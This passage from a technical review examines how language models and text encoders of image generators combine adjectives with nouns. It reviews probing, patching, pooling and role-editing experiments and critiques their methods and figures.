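For the third, the researchers wrote 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and the models had to choose which compound was closer in meaning to the base word. Here the right answer is "trenchcoat", because a turncoat is a traitor. No general rule for adding "turn" to "coat" produces that meaning, so a model has to learn it for the whole word, as it learns who Michael Jordan is.

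Dhar and colleagues tested 12 models from four families and found that larger and instruction-tuned versions often did worse. On the "coat" task, accuracy fell from 77 per cent in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to 45 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter version. But linear probes trained on the models' internal vectors for the first two datasets beat a random baseline in every family. For the third dataset, the researchers compared the vectors' similarities directly and also got above-chance results. They conclude that the models represent the right information but don't reliably use it.

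Some of the task scores may not measure understanding. On the "small elephant" dataset, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on F1, a measure that averages performance over the two possible answers. If each answer is correct half the time, a model that always gives the same answer scores 66.67 for that answer and 0 for the other, which averages to 33.33. On the "alleged thief" dataset, three models all scored 78.49, which would fit a constant answer if about 85 per cent of the correct answers were the same. These models may have had trouble with the question format rather than with adjectives.

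The probes had an advantage too, because they learned from thousands of labelled examples. A probe might learn from the adjective alone that "red" usually carries over to the broader category and "small" doesn't. The gap between the probes and the models' answers is therefore weak evidence that a model composed the phrase but failed to use the result. The vectors came from the task question as a whole, so they also don't show whether any composition happened at the noun.

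### What "dark" describes in "dark red car"

When a noun phrase has more than one modifier, a model also has to represent which word modifies which. In "dark red car", "dark" describes the red, while in "big red car", "big" describes the car. A vector at "car" can contain all three words without recording this difference.

A sum could record it if the model collects the words along different routes. Suppose that "red" first collects "dark", and "car" then collects the result, with the same matrix A at both steps. For the big car, suppose that "car" collects both adjectives directly:

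dark red car = car + A · (red + A · dark) = car + A · red + A² · dark

big red car = car + A · red + A · big

"Dark" has passed through A twice and "big" only once, so the total indicates that "dark" modifies "red". But this works only if attention moves each modifier directly to the word it modifies. An attention head that always copies from the previous token would carry "big" through "red" too, giving A² · big. The two phrases would then have the same form, and later layers would have to use the words themselves to determine that "dark" can describe a colour and "big" can't.

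Sometimes the words in a noun phrase don't determine its meaning. A "small car factory" may be a factory for small cars or a small factory for cars. If only the next sentence shows which is meant, a left-to-right model must either represent both readings at "factory" or return to the separate words later.

Nagar and colleagues tested only two-word phrases and left multiple modifiers to future work. The patching experiment with the red cup could be extended to test them. One prompt would mention a dark red cup and ask whether its colour is dark or pale, and another would mention a big red cup and ask whether it is big or small. The experimenter would then replace only the vector at "red", layer by layer, with the one from "pale red cup" or "small red cup". If the model moves information from each adjective to the word it modifies, the patch should change the answer about shade much more than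 the answer about size, because "dark" modifies "red" while "big" modifies "cup". Equal effects would suggest that the vector at "red" carries information about whatever word comes before it, and the vector at "cup" might then contain both adjectives without showing what each one describes.

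## Text encoders of image generators: a dog that does not carry its green

In a text-to-image generator, a text encoder, which is a language model or part of one, turns the prompt into a vector for each token. An image model then uses those vectors to turn random noise into a picture. This gives researchers another way to read the vector at a noun: they can give it to the image model without the rest of the prompt and look at the picture. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reports that in "a green dog", the vector at "dog" conveys nothing visible about "green". This result needs explaining, because *From Tokens to Words*, also led by Kaplan, found that language models combine the pieces of a split word at its last token.

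### Drawing one token at a time

The researchers first encode the whole prompt, which gives a vector e(i) at each position i. They then encode a sequence made up entirely of padding tokens, the meaningless tokens that bring every prompt to the same length, which gives the vectors p(i). If S is the set of tokens they want to examine, the image model receives:

e(i) if i is in S, and p(i) otherwise

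They replace the vectors only after encoding, when the encoder could already have added information about "green" to the vector for "dog". A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, then judges what the pictures show.

The technique comes from *Padding Tone* (2025), which also supports the choice of filler. In the generator FLUX, replacing the prompt's padding vectors with clean ones hardly changed how well the images matched the prompt, so the encoder seems to put little information about the prompt into the padding.

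Kaplan, Toker and colleagues tested four generators:

| Generator | Text encoder | What a token can attend to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX-schnell and FLUX-dev | T5-XXL | The whole prompt |
| SDXL-Turbo | CLIP | Itself and earlier tokens |
| Sana | Based on Gemma | Itself and earlier tokens |

Most of the results come from FLUX-schnell and 1,053 prompts from two public collections. A language model divided the prompts into lexical items, which are single words or fixed expressions such as "hot air balloon". An ordinary phrase like "green dog" counts as two items.

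If the vector at "dog" produced a green dog, that would show that the colour had reached "dog" in a form the image model could use. A dog of another colour would be weaker evidence that the colour had not reached "dog", because the vector may contain "green" in a form the image model does not use. Image models do fail to use information about whole items in this way. When FLUX couldn't draw an item, the researchers used Patchscopes to make T5 describe it, and the description was accurate in 67 per cent of cases. For "tuba", T5 described a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece.

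The method also can't detect anything that doesn't show up in a picture, such as the difference between a thief and an alleged thief. It tests only the encoder's final output. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) generates images from the encoder's intermediate layers, which could show whether a colour reaches the noun in one layer and fades in later ones.

### "Gate" and "lic"

In 89 per cent of cases, at least one token could produce an image of the whole item by itself, and usually only one or two could. The vector at "Gate" produces an image of San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican. Neither "Gate" nor "lic" is the last token of its item.

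For 88 per cent of the items in the other 11 per cent, the image model couldn't draw the item from all its tokens together either, so these cases don't show that the information is spread across tokens. The remaining items, about 1.3 per cent of the total, needed more than one token.

The researchers then removed every token that couldn't produce its item and generated the full picture from the rest. Of the images that had matched the prompt, 98 per cent still did, and 21 per cent of the failures were corrected. If 800 of 1,000 original images were good, removing the tokens would spoil 16 of them and repair 42 of the 200 bad ones. Repairs would outnumber losses as long as fewer than about 91 per cent of the original images were good. Some failures might also be corrected by any small change to the input, so removing tokens at random would have been a useful control.

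This is good evidence that one position can be enough for a word or name, at least for drawing it. But the experiment treats "green" and "dog" as separate items and keeps at least one token for each wherever it can, so it doesn't test whether the "dog" token alone could represent both.

### How often does one word reach another?

To test for flow between items, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues generated one image from an item's vectors in the full prompt and another from the same item encoded alone. They counted flow only if another item appeared in the first image but not in the second. In "a pool by a table", the vector at "pool" produces a pool table, while "pool" encoded alone produces a swimming pool.

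They found no flow between items in 89 per cent of cases. We can learn little about adjectives from this figure, because it pools all pairs of items in a prompt. "A green dog and a red car" contains four items, which make 12 pairs counting each direction separately, and only two of those pairs run from an adjective to its own noun. If there were always flow in those two pairs and never in the others, 10 of the 12 pairs, or 83 per cent, would still show no flow.

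So the overall figure could be true even if many nouns receive information from their adjectives. An earlier version of the paper gives "black" and "bear" in "a black bear" as an example of proper flow. The green dog example shows that a noun can lack its colour in this test, but not how often that happens.

The test also can't detect some flows. If "banana" alone already produces a yellow banana, adding "yellow" to the prompt won't register as flow, even if the encoder passes information from "yellow" to "banana".

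### Encoders that read left to right

T5's encoder has no causal mask, so it doesn't have to combine the information from a name's tokens at the last one. If that explains why "lic" and "Gate" can represent their items, encoders with a causal mask should tend to gather this information at the last token.

In Sana, when an item has several tokens, typically only the last one can produce it. In SDXL-Turbo, the last token is also usually the one that works, if any does, but 55 per cent of items had no token that worked, compared with 11 per cent in FLUX.

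Part of that gap probably comes from the method. CLIP's training concentrates the meaning of a caption in an end token. Images generated from that token alone matched the prompt 62 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the full prompt. Testing any other token means replacing the end token with padding, which may remove an input that SDXL-Turbo normally relies on. Sana's end token has no such role, so this concentration isn't a general result of processing text from left to right.

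Flow between items was also more common in Sana, at 17.45 per cent of pairs against 10.45 per cent in FLUX. If both figures count each pair in both directions, the causal mask rules out flow in half of Sana's pairs, and the rate among pairs where flow is possible would be about 35 per cent.

One of Sana's prompts, "a black baseball hat with a flame decal on it", is similar to "red car". The words "black baseball" affected the image from "hat", and "flame" affected the image from "decal", but the nouns did not affect the images from their modifiers. We would expect this if a left-to-right encoder collects modifiers at the head noun. However, this is only one example, and T5 and Gemma also differ in size and training.

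*DiT-Air* (2025) made a closer comparison between two versions of CLIP, one with a causal mask and one without. The two did about equally well at standard classification and retrieval, but image generators followed prompts better with the version that reads in both directions. The mask wasn't the only difference, because during training the causal version summarised a caption with its last token, while the other used an average over all tokens. The experiment also doesn't show where either version stores an adjective.

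*TIE* (2026) found that masking an attribute in CLIP's first attention layer often removed or weakened it in the image, while masking it in later layers had much less effect. This would fit an early transfer from adjective to noun, which also seems likely in ordinary language models.

Information about an adjective can move early and still reach the wrong noun. In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) measured how much each token contributes to another through attention by the length of the vector it adds. For "a green bench and a red car", "green" contributed heavily to "car" in the last layer of CLIP. In T5, "red" contributed more to "car", and "green" more to "bench".

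They repeated the measurement on 1,362 prompts of this form and counted the layers in which a noun drew more on the wrong adjective than on the right one. CLIP made this mistake much more often than T5, even though they checked only the second noun in CLIP and both nouns in T5. T5 seems to send information from adjectives to nouns too, but to choose the adjective better, so its advantage isn't that it keeps words apart. However, the length of a contribution doesn't show what information it contains.

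### The colour may be there without being used

Other work with T5 found the colour at the noun directly. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small image models on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". They modelled T5's vector at the second shape, here "circle", as a sum:

v = shape 2 + colour 2 + shape 1 + relation

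The table shows how much of the vector's variance each part explained on its own account, first in T5's output and then after the image model's first transformation of it:

| Part | T5's output | Inside the image model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second shape | 37.5% | 14.9% |
| Its colour | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| First shape | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Spatial relation | 12.1% | 21.3% |

The token "circle" is the same whether the circle is red or blue, so the 4.7 per cent is evidence that the colour reaches the noun in T5. The component is small, but the trained image model gave it more weight. Changing the relation part of the vector moved the objects in the picture without changing their shapes or colours, which shows that the model used that part.

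The evidence that the image model used the colour information at the noun is weaker. Hiding the colour words from the image model had little effect, while hiding the second shape lowered accuracy on shape, colour pairing and position by 50 per cent. But there were only two colours and the two objects never shared one, so if the researchers hid only "blue", the model could have inferred it from "red".

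In FLUX, the token "dog" may therefore also contain some information about "green". The model can get that information directly from the token "green", so learning to use a weaker copy at "dog" would help it little.

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, show that some image models need little from the noun's vector. They replaced each word's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences where it appeared at the same position. An averaged vector for "dog" can encode that the word is third in the prompt, but not that this dog is green. They tested Stable Diffusion 3 and two versions of FLUX, and used a vision-language model to compare the images with normal ones.

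For most models and sets of prompts, the images without context were at least as good as the normal images in 65 per cent or more of comparisons. The normal images were at least as good in 70 to 90 per cent, so context still helped somewhat. Even without context, the models could distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box", which contain the same words. The models themselves must have matched each colour to its box, presumably from the word order.

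Older generators rarely managed this. With the averaged vectors, SDXL's images were at least as good as its normal ones in only 4 per cent of comparisons, and Stable Diffusion 2.1's in 0.2 per cent. Both use a U-Net, an older design based on convolutions, while FLUX uses a transformer. Spingarn and colleagues also compared the two designs with the same T5 encoder on a simpler task, where the transformer scored 68 per cent and the U-Net 26 per cent.

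This complicates the comparison between FLUX and SDXL-Turbo, which differ in their image models as well as their encoders. Sana's image model is also a transformer, so its results are a better test of reading direction.

Wang and colleagues found that the same model design can learn either method. When they replaced T5 with a random vector for each token plus a code for its position, the image model still matched colours to shapes in about 86 per cent of images. Without the position codes, that fell to 42 per cent. Adding "the" before the second object disrupted the model trained on T5 more, cutting its accuracy on spatial relations from 81 to 50 per cent, but it still paired colours with shapes correctly.

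*NumColor* (2026), which lets users specify exact colours by number, suggests the opposite. It reports that a new colour vector attaches to an object only if it enters before T5 processes the prompt. Vectors added afterwards may have lacked the positional information that the averaged ones kept, which would reconcile the two results.

FLUX could also combine "green" with "dog" after encoding. According to *Padding Tone*, the text vectors in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 keep changing while the image forms, because text and image positions attend to each other. The vector at "dog" could take in the colour at that stage, and a test of the encoder's output would not detect it.

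### Flow to the wrong word

Image generators often mix up words that should stay separate. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) showed this in an early system. Given the prompt "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", many generators draw a baseball bat.

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues set aside pairs that belong together, such as "old" and "man" in "a portrait of an old man", and found unwanted flow in 6.5 per cent of cases. They then expanded the earlier set of prompts to 110, of which 104 produced the wrong meaning in FLUX. They encoded the affected word or phrase separately and put the result back into the otherwise unchanged encoded prompt, which removed 85 per cent of the errors. This is strong evidence that the mistake was already in the encoder's vector for that item.

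In generators that use CLIP, correcting the noun's vector may not be enough. CLIP pads the prompt with copies of its end token, and *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024) reports that these collect attributes from every object. *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) therefore replaces the end tokens with ones that contain no attributes. It also adds the adjective's vector to the noun's, so the noun's vector includes the colour even if the encoder did not put it there.

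Kaplan, Toker and colleagues tested Google's Nano-Banana, whose internal vectors outsiders can't inspect, on 110 prompts. They changed the misleading word in each prompt, for example from "baseball stadium" to "football stadium", and counted an error if only the changed prompt gave the right meaning. Nano-Banana made errors on 26 per cent of the prompts, compared with 94 per cent for FLUX-schnell. Nano-Banana's rate rose to 42 per cent when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one. A left-to-right encoder could pass the wrong meaning on only in this order, but one can't tell from the pictures alone whether the error arose in the encoder or in the image model.

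## Is one position enough? Pooling and editing tests

The strongest claim about the last position is that it is sufficient, which implies that after the early layers a model could lose the vectors of the phrase's other tokens and still work as before. In image generators, dropping most of a prompt's tokens hardly changed the picture, but that experiment kept tokens for both the adjective and the noun. Two studies of language models come closer to testing the claim. One merges a phrase into a single vector partway through the model, and the other edits the model's vectors to change which noun an adjective describes.

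### Merging a phrase partway through the model

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, ran models up to a chosen layer, merged the vectors of each word or phrase into one, and let the remaining layers continue with the shorter sequence. They call this constituent-aware pooling, and they tried four rules for merging. Suppose the vector at "red" is (4, 0) and the vector at "car" is (1, 3):

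| Rule | Merged vector for "red car" |
| --- | --- |
| Average | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Sum | (5, 3) |
| Maximum in each place | (4, 3) |
| Last token | (1, 3) |

The last-token rule tests the claim about the last position most directly. It keeps the vector that the model produced at "car" and deletes the one at "red". Apart from the shift in positions, this has the same effect as blocking every later token from attending to "red" from that layer onwards. The other rules create vectors that the model would not normally produce, so they may fail just because later layers can't use an average.

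The researchers tested eight models from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to name the word for a dictionary definition, give a synonym, or give a broader category, as in "hexagon is a type of", where the answer is "polygon". For each model, the researchers used only the questions it had answered correctly before merging, which were between 7 and 25 per cent of the definition questions. A loss of 20 per cent means one in five of those correct answers became wrong after merging.

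### Results for split words

In the first version of the test, the researchers merged only the pieces of split words. The table shows the losses on the definition task for the largest model in each family, before any fine-tuning. Depth is the point in the model where they merged the vectors.

| Model | Average, 1% depth | Average, 25% | Average, 75% | Last token, 1% depth | Last token, 25% | Last token, 75% |
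| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 9.2% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 23.1% | 19.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 14.9% | 17.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 23.5% | 16.2% | 31.0% | 98.5% | 88.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.0% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 60.4% |

Sums did about as well as averages, as expected, since the two differ only in length and each block rescales its input before using it. On this task, the last-token rule caused early losses of over 90 per cent only in Gemma and Llama, although Aljaafari and colleagues write that it did so across models.

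The small losses in GPT-2 and Qwen are less reassuring than they look, because there was little to merge. Merging shortened their definition prompts by only 3 per cent on average. One merge shortens a 20-token prompt by 5 per cent, so if most prompts were about that length, at least two-fifths of those must have contained no split words. GPT-2 Large's 19 per cent loss would then have come from the remaining prompts, where the loss would be about a third or more.

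The Llama result is strange in the opposite way. Merging removed only about 10 per cent of Llama's tokens, yet it ruined almost every answer. This conflicts with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-7B could read a fused vector in place of a word's pieces with almost no loss of accuracy. The 10 per cent figure is also higher than one would expect, because Llama 3 has a much larger vocabulary than GPT-2 and should split fewer words.

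One possible explanation is that the procedure deleted the special token that Llama and Gemma normally place at the start of a text. The last-token rule would have deleted it if the procedure treated it as part of the first word. Many attention heads direct their spare attention to that token, and a model can break down without it. One extra merge in a prompt of 14 tokens would also account for the difference between 3 and 10 per cent. This explanation is speculative, but repeating the test with the start token left in place would show whether it is right. Until then, the losses in Llama and Gemma are weak evidence about words.

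In the other two tasks, merging in early layers made every model lose most of its answers, whichever rule the researchers used. For example, when they merged a quarter of the way through the layers, Qwen2.5-3B lost 90 per cent of its synonyms with averaging and 91 per cent with the last-token rule. These prompts contain only one informative word, so the rest of the text can't make up for damage to it.

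### Results for phrases

For whole phrases, the researchers used a parser to decide which tokens belong together. They left out Gemma and Llama because merging phrases made their output unusable. The losses on the definition task were:

| Model | Average, 25% depth | Last token, 25% | Average, 75% | Last token, 75% | Average, 100% | Last token, 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 87.9% | 80.1% | 78.7% | 57.7% | 45.1% | 15.7% |
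| GPT-2 Large | 78.2% | 86.3% | 42.1% | 32.8% | 24.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.8% | 84.4% | 58.0% | 45.3% | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.7% | 81.7% | 64.6% | 31.6% | 60.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.9% | 88.2% | 74.7% | 39.9% | 62.2% | 2.4% |

A quarter of the way through the model, the last token was a very poor substitute for the whole phrase. If that position were enough on its own after the early layers, these losses should have been small.

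By three-quarters of the way through the model, the last-token rule did better than averaging in all five models, but part of this advantage has nothing to do with phrases. The model predicts its answer from the vector at the final position in the prompt. The last-token rule never changes that vector, whereas averaging may mix it with its neighbours, for example by merging the words of "is called a". At the end of the model, only that vector affects the prediction, so the small losses in the last column don't show that the last token can represent a phrase.

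The phrases may also have been much longer than "red car". Aljaafari and colleagues report their parser's accuracy at its default level, the largest constituents in a sentence. If they merged tokens at that level, a whole definition could have become one vector. Their example definition of "dog" begins with "A domesticated carnivorous mammal" and ends with "a barking or howling voice", so the last-token rule would keep "voice" and delete the head noun, "mammal". A model could fail that test and still be able to use "car" in place of "red car".

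### Is composition spread over the layers?

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models combine a phrase's tokens gradually across layers rather than at any particular layer. They suggest that training encourages models to keep tokens separate early on and combine them later, because tokenizers leave little overlap between the information in neighbouring tokens and training directly rewards only the final prediction.

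If merging a phrase's tokens causes a smaller loss in later layers, this could mean that the model has combined the phrase by then, or that later positions have already read what they need from the separate tokens. In later layers, information about a noun has moved to the end of the prompt, so merging the noun's phrase should do little harm even if the model never combined it.

For words split into several tokens, the results even fit the idea that the model combines the pieces early. With averages, Llama's loss fell from 25 per cent at the start of the model to 6 per cent a quarter of the way through, which is roughly where Kaplan and colleagues could recover whole words from their last pieces.

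The researchers ran three controls to check whether the merged vectors were simply too unusual for the later layers. They used fine-tuned models, merged only split words, and averaged over the four rules. The table gives the share of correct answers that survived merging a quarter of the way through:

| Procedure | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-3B | GPT-2 Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal merging | 67.4% | 68.9% | 92.3% |
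| Merged vector rescaled to the original length | 58.5% | 67.1% | 95.0% |
| Random groups of tokens | 23.8% | 39.0% | 37.0% |
| Merged vector repeated at every original position | 21.2% | 3.0% | 9.7% |

The rescaling control suggests that a vector's length isn't the main problem, but an average also has an unusual direction, which rescaling doesn't change. Random groups did much worse than real words, which implies that the pieces of a word are easier to merge than unrelated tokens. This comparison is fair only if the random groups matched the real words in number and size.

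The last control repeated merged vectors to avoid shortening the sequence, but it cut GPT-2 Large's accuracy to 9.7 per cent. This result is hard to interpret because many of GPT-2's prompts probably had no split words, and the control should have left those prompts unchanged. The procedure may have altered more than intended, so we can't use it to measure how much damage comes from the shorter sequence.

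The researchers also report that larger models are more fragile, though the two Llama models were an exception. Averaging the pieces of words a quarter of the way through the model made the three Qwen models lose 4.2, 4.5 and 8.6 per cent of their answers, in order of size, and the larger GPT-2 lost more than the smaller one. But Llama-3-3B lost 8.1 per cent and Llama-3-8B only 5.9 per cent. The models were also tested on different questions, because each test included only questions that the model had already answered correctly. Larger models answered more questions correctly, so their tests probably included harder ones, where a small disturbance is enough to change the answer.

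The pooling tests therefore give some evidence, mainly for long phrases, that the vector at the head noun is not enough on its own. They give little evidence about whether information from the other words reaches the head noun or whether the model uses it there, since a model can use what is stored at "car" and still depend on the vector at "red".

### Storing each word with its role

An editing test can change one piece of information and leave every token in place. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to a model's vectors and used it to make such edits.

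The formula describes a sentence as a set of fillers, which are its words, and roles, which are their places in the structure. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the filler "polite" has the role of object adjective. To combine a filler f with a role r, the formula multiplies every number in f by every number in r, an operation called the tensor product and written f ⊗ r. Suppose "polite" is (2, 1), the object-adjective role is (1, 0), and the subject-adjective role is (0, 1). Then:

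polite ⊗ object adjective = (2, 0, 1, 0)

polite ⊗ subject adjective = (0, 2, 0, 1)

The same word gives a different result in each role, so adding up all the pairs doesn't lose track of which word goes where. A matrix W and a constant b then convert the total into a vector of the model's own size:

v = W · (f(1) ⊗ r(1) + f(2) ⊗ r(2) + …) + b

For any one role, this is equivalent to multiplying the filler by a fixed matrix, so the formula is a sum of transformed parts. "Polite" adds the same vector to "economists" as to "tourists", as long as the roles are the same. Replacing the model's vectors with the formula's therefore also tests composition, because the model's answers should get worse if they depend on an interaction between "polite" and "economists".

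McCoy and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, code and three grammar tasks, such as changing a sentence from past to present tense. They replaced the vectors in all layers at every input token that varied between prompts. With the best set of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

That version of the formula assumed that each token's vector contains the token itself and all earlier tokens. A version in which each vector contained only its own token did worse on all six tasks. This is evidence of arrival, since it suggests that information about earlier words reaches later positions and that the model loses accuracy without it. However, the formula includes every earlier word at every later position, so its success doesn't show that the head noun has a special role.

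It is also evidence that these tasks don't require composition. To put "The polite economists stopped the tourists" into the present tense, you need to know which word goes where, but not what a polite economist is like. Small deviations from the sum may matter in other tasks. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* fitted the same kind of formula to the vector at the full stop after simple sentences. The formula explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in each of three language models, which may leave a substantial part unexplained.

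In a more extreme case, the vector at a full stop can encode a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding sentence from that vector alone, in seven language models. It usually reproduced more than half of the complex sentences word for word, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". The small vocabulary made the task easier, but the vector evidently encoded the adjectives and their places in the sentence. The result doesn't show whether the language models ever use this information, because a newly trained network did the reconstruction.

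### Giving "polite" to the economists

To change which noun "polite" describes, McCoy and colleagues subtract the adjective in its old role and add it in its new one:

v(edited) = v − W · (polite ⊗ object adjective) + W · (polite ⊗ subject adjective)

The text still reads "The economists stopped the polite tourists", but after the edit GPT-OSS should respond as if it read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense task, that means answering "The polite economists stop the tourists". Edits that moved adjectives succeeded in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent for relative clauses and 89 per cent for prepositional phrases. The average over 31 types of edit in the six tasks was 90 per cent.

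The equation simplifies what they did, because they edited many vectors at once. Under the formula, every later token also holds a copy of each word, so changing "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet" means editing "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop in every layer. Each position needs a slightly different edit, because the role also depends on the token that holds the copy.

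Whether an edit works depends on sentence structure, not just word order. In a further check with relative clauses and prepositional phrases, edits that respected sentence structure worked at least 94 per cent of the time. Edits that matched only the linear order usually worked less than 10 per cent of the time, but this reached 53 per cent for some relative clauses.

These results show that GPT-OSS uses the information that the edits change, but the successful edits covered too many positions to show where the model reads it.

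*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* applied the formula to one position at a time. The paper calculated the difference between "actor" and "linguist" in the subject role and added it to the existing vector, whereas ordinary activation patching copies a vector from another prompt. Across all layers and positions, the effects of calculated and ordinary patches had a correlation above 0.999 in each of three models. So a patch at one position seems to work by exchanging one filler for another in the same role. The sentences had no adjectives, and no patch changed the sentence's structure.

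### Editing one position or many

McCoy and colleagues repeated their edits but changed only the vectors at the target word, not the copies at other tokens. Replacing one word with another worked almost as well as before, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. They conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at its own position, while information about structure is spread over many positions.

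This is evidence against the idea that the model gets a modifier's identity mainly from the noun's position. If replacing "polite" with "clever" at the adjective's position alone changes the answer, any copy of "polite" at "tourists" must have little influence. But the tasks favour this outcome, because GPT-OSS has to repeat the words of the sentence exactly. A question about how the tourists behaved might depend more on the noun's position, just as the last token of a name is more useful for recovering facts than exact wording.

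The conclusion also assumes that the other vectors stayed unchanged during a local edit. If the model recomputed them after the edit, attention would carry "clever" from the edited position to every later token, much as if someone had changed the word in the prompt. The local edit would then succeed no matter which position the model normally reads the adjective from.

The failure of local role edits is better evidence that one position isn't enough, because the vector at "polite" can't determine by itself which noun the adjective describes. These edits could fail for at least two reasons. Later tokens may still represent "polite" as describing the tourists, which would conflict with the edited vector. Or the model may need information about "polite" at "economists", which comes before the adjective and so can't contain that information unless it is edited too.

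Only the second reason would mean that the noun's position has a special role, and the local edits don't test it because they targeted the adjective. A more direct experiment would remove "polite" from the vector at "tourists", add it to the one at "economists", and hold all the other vectors fixed. If GPT-OSS then answered "The polite economists stop the tourists", the two nouns' vectors would be enough to determine which noun the adjective describes. If it didn't, adding the edits at the other positions one by one could show which of those positions are also needed.
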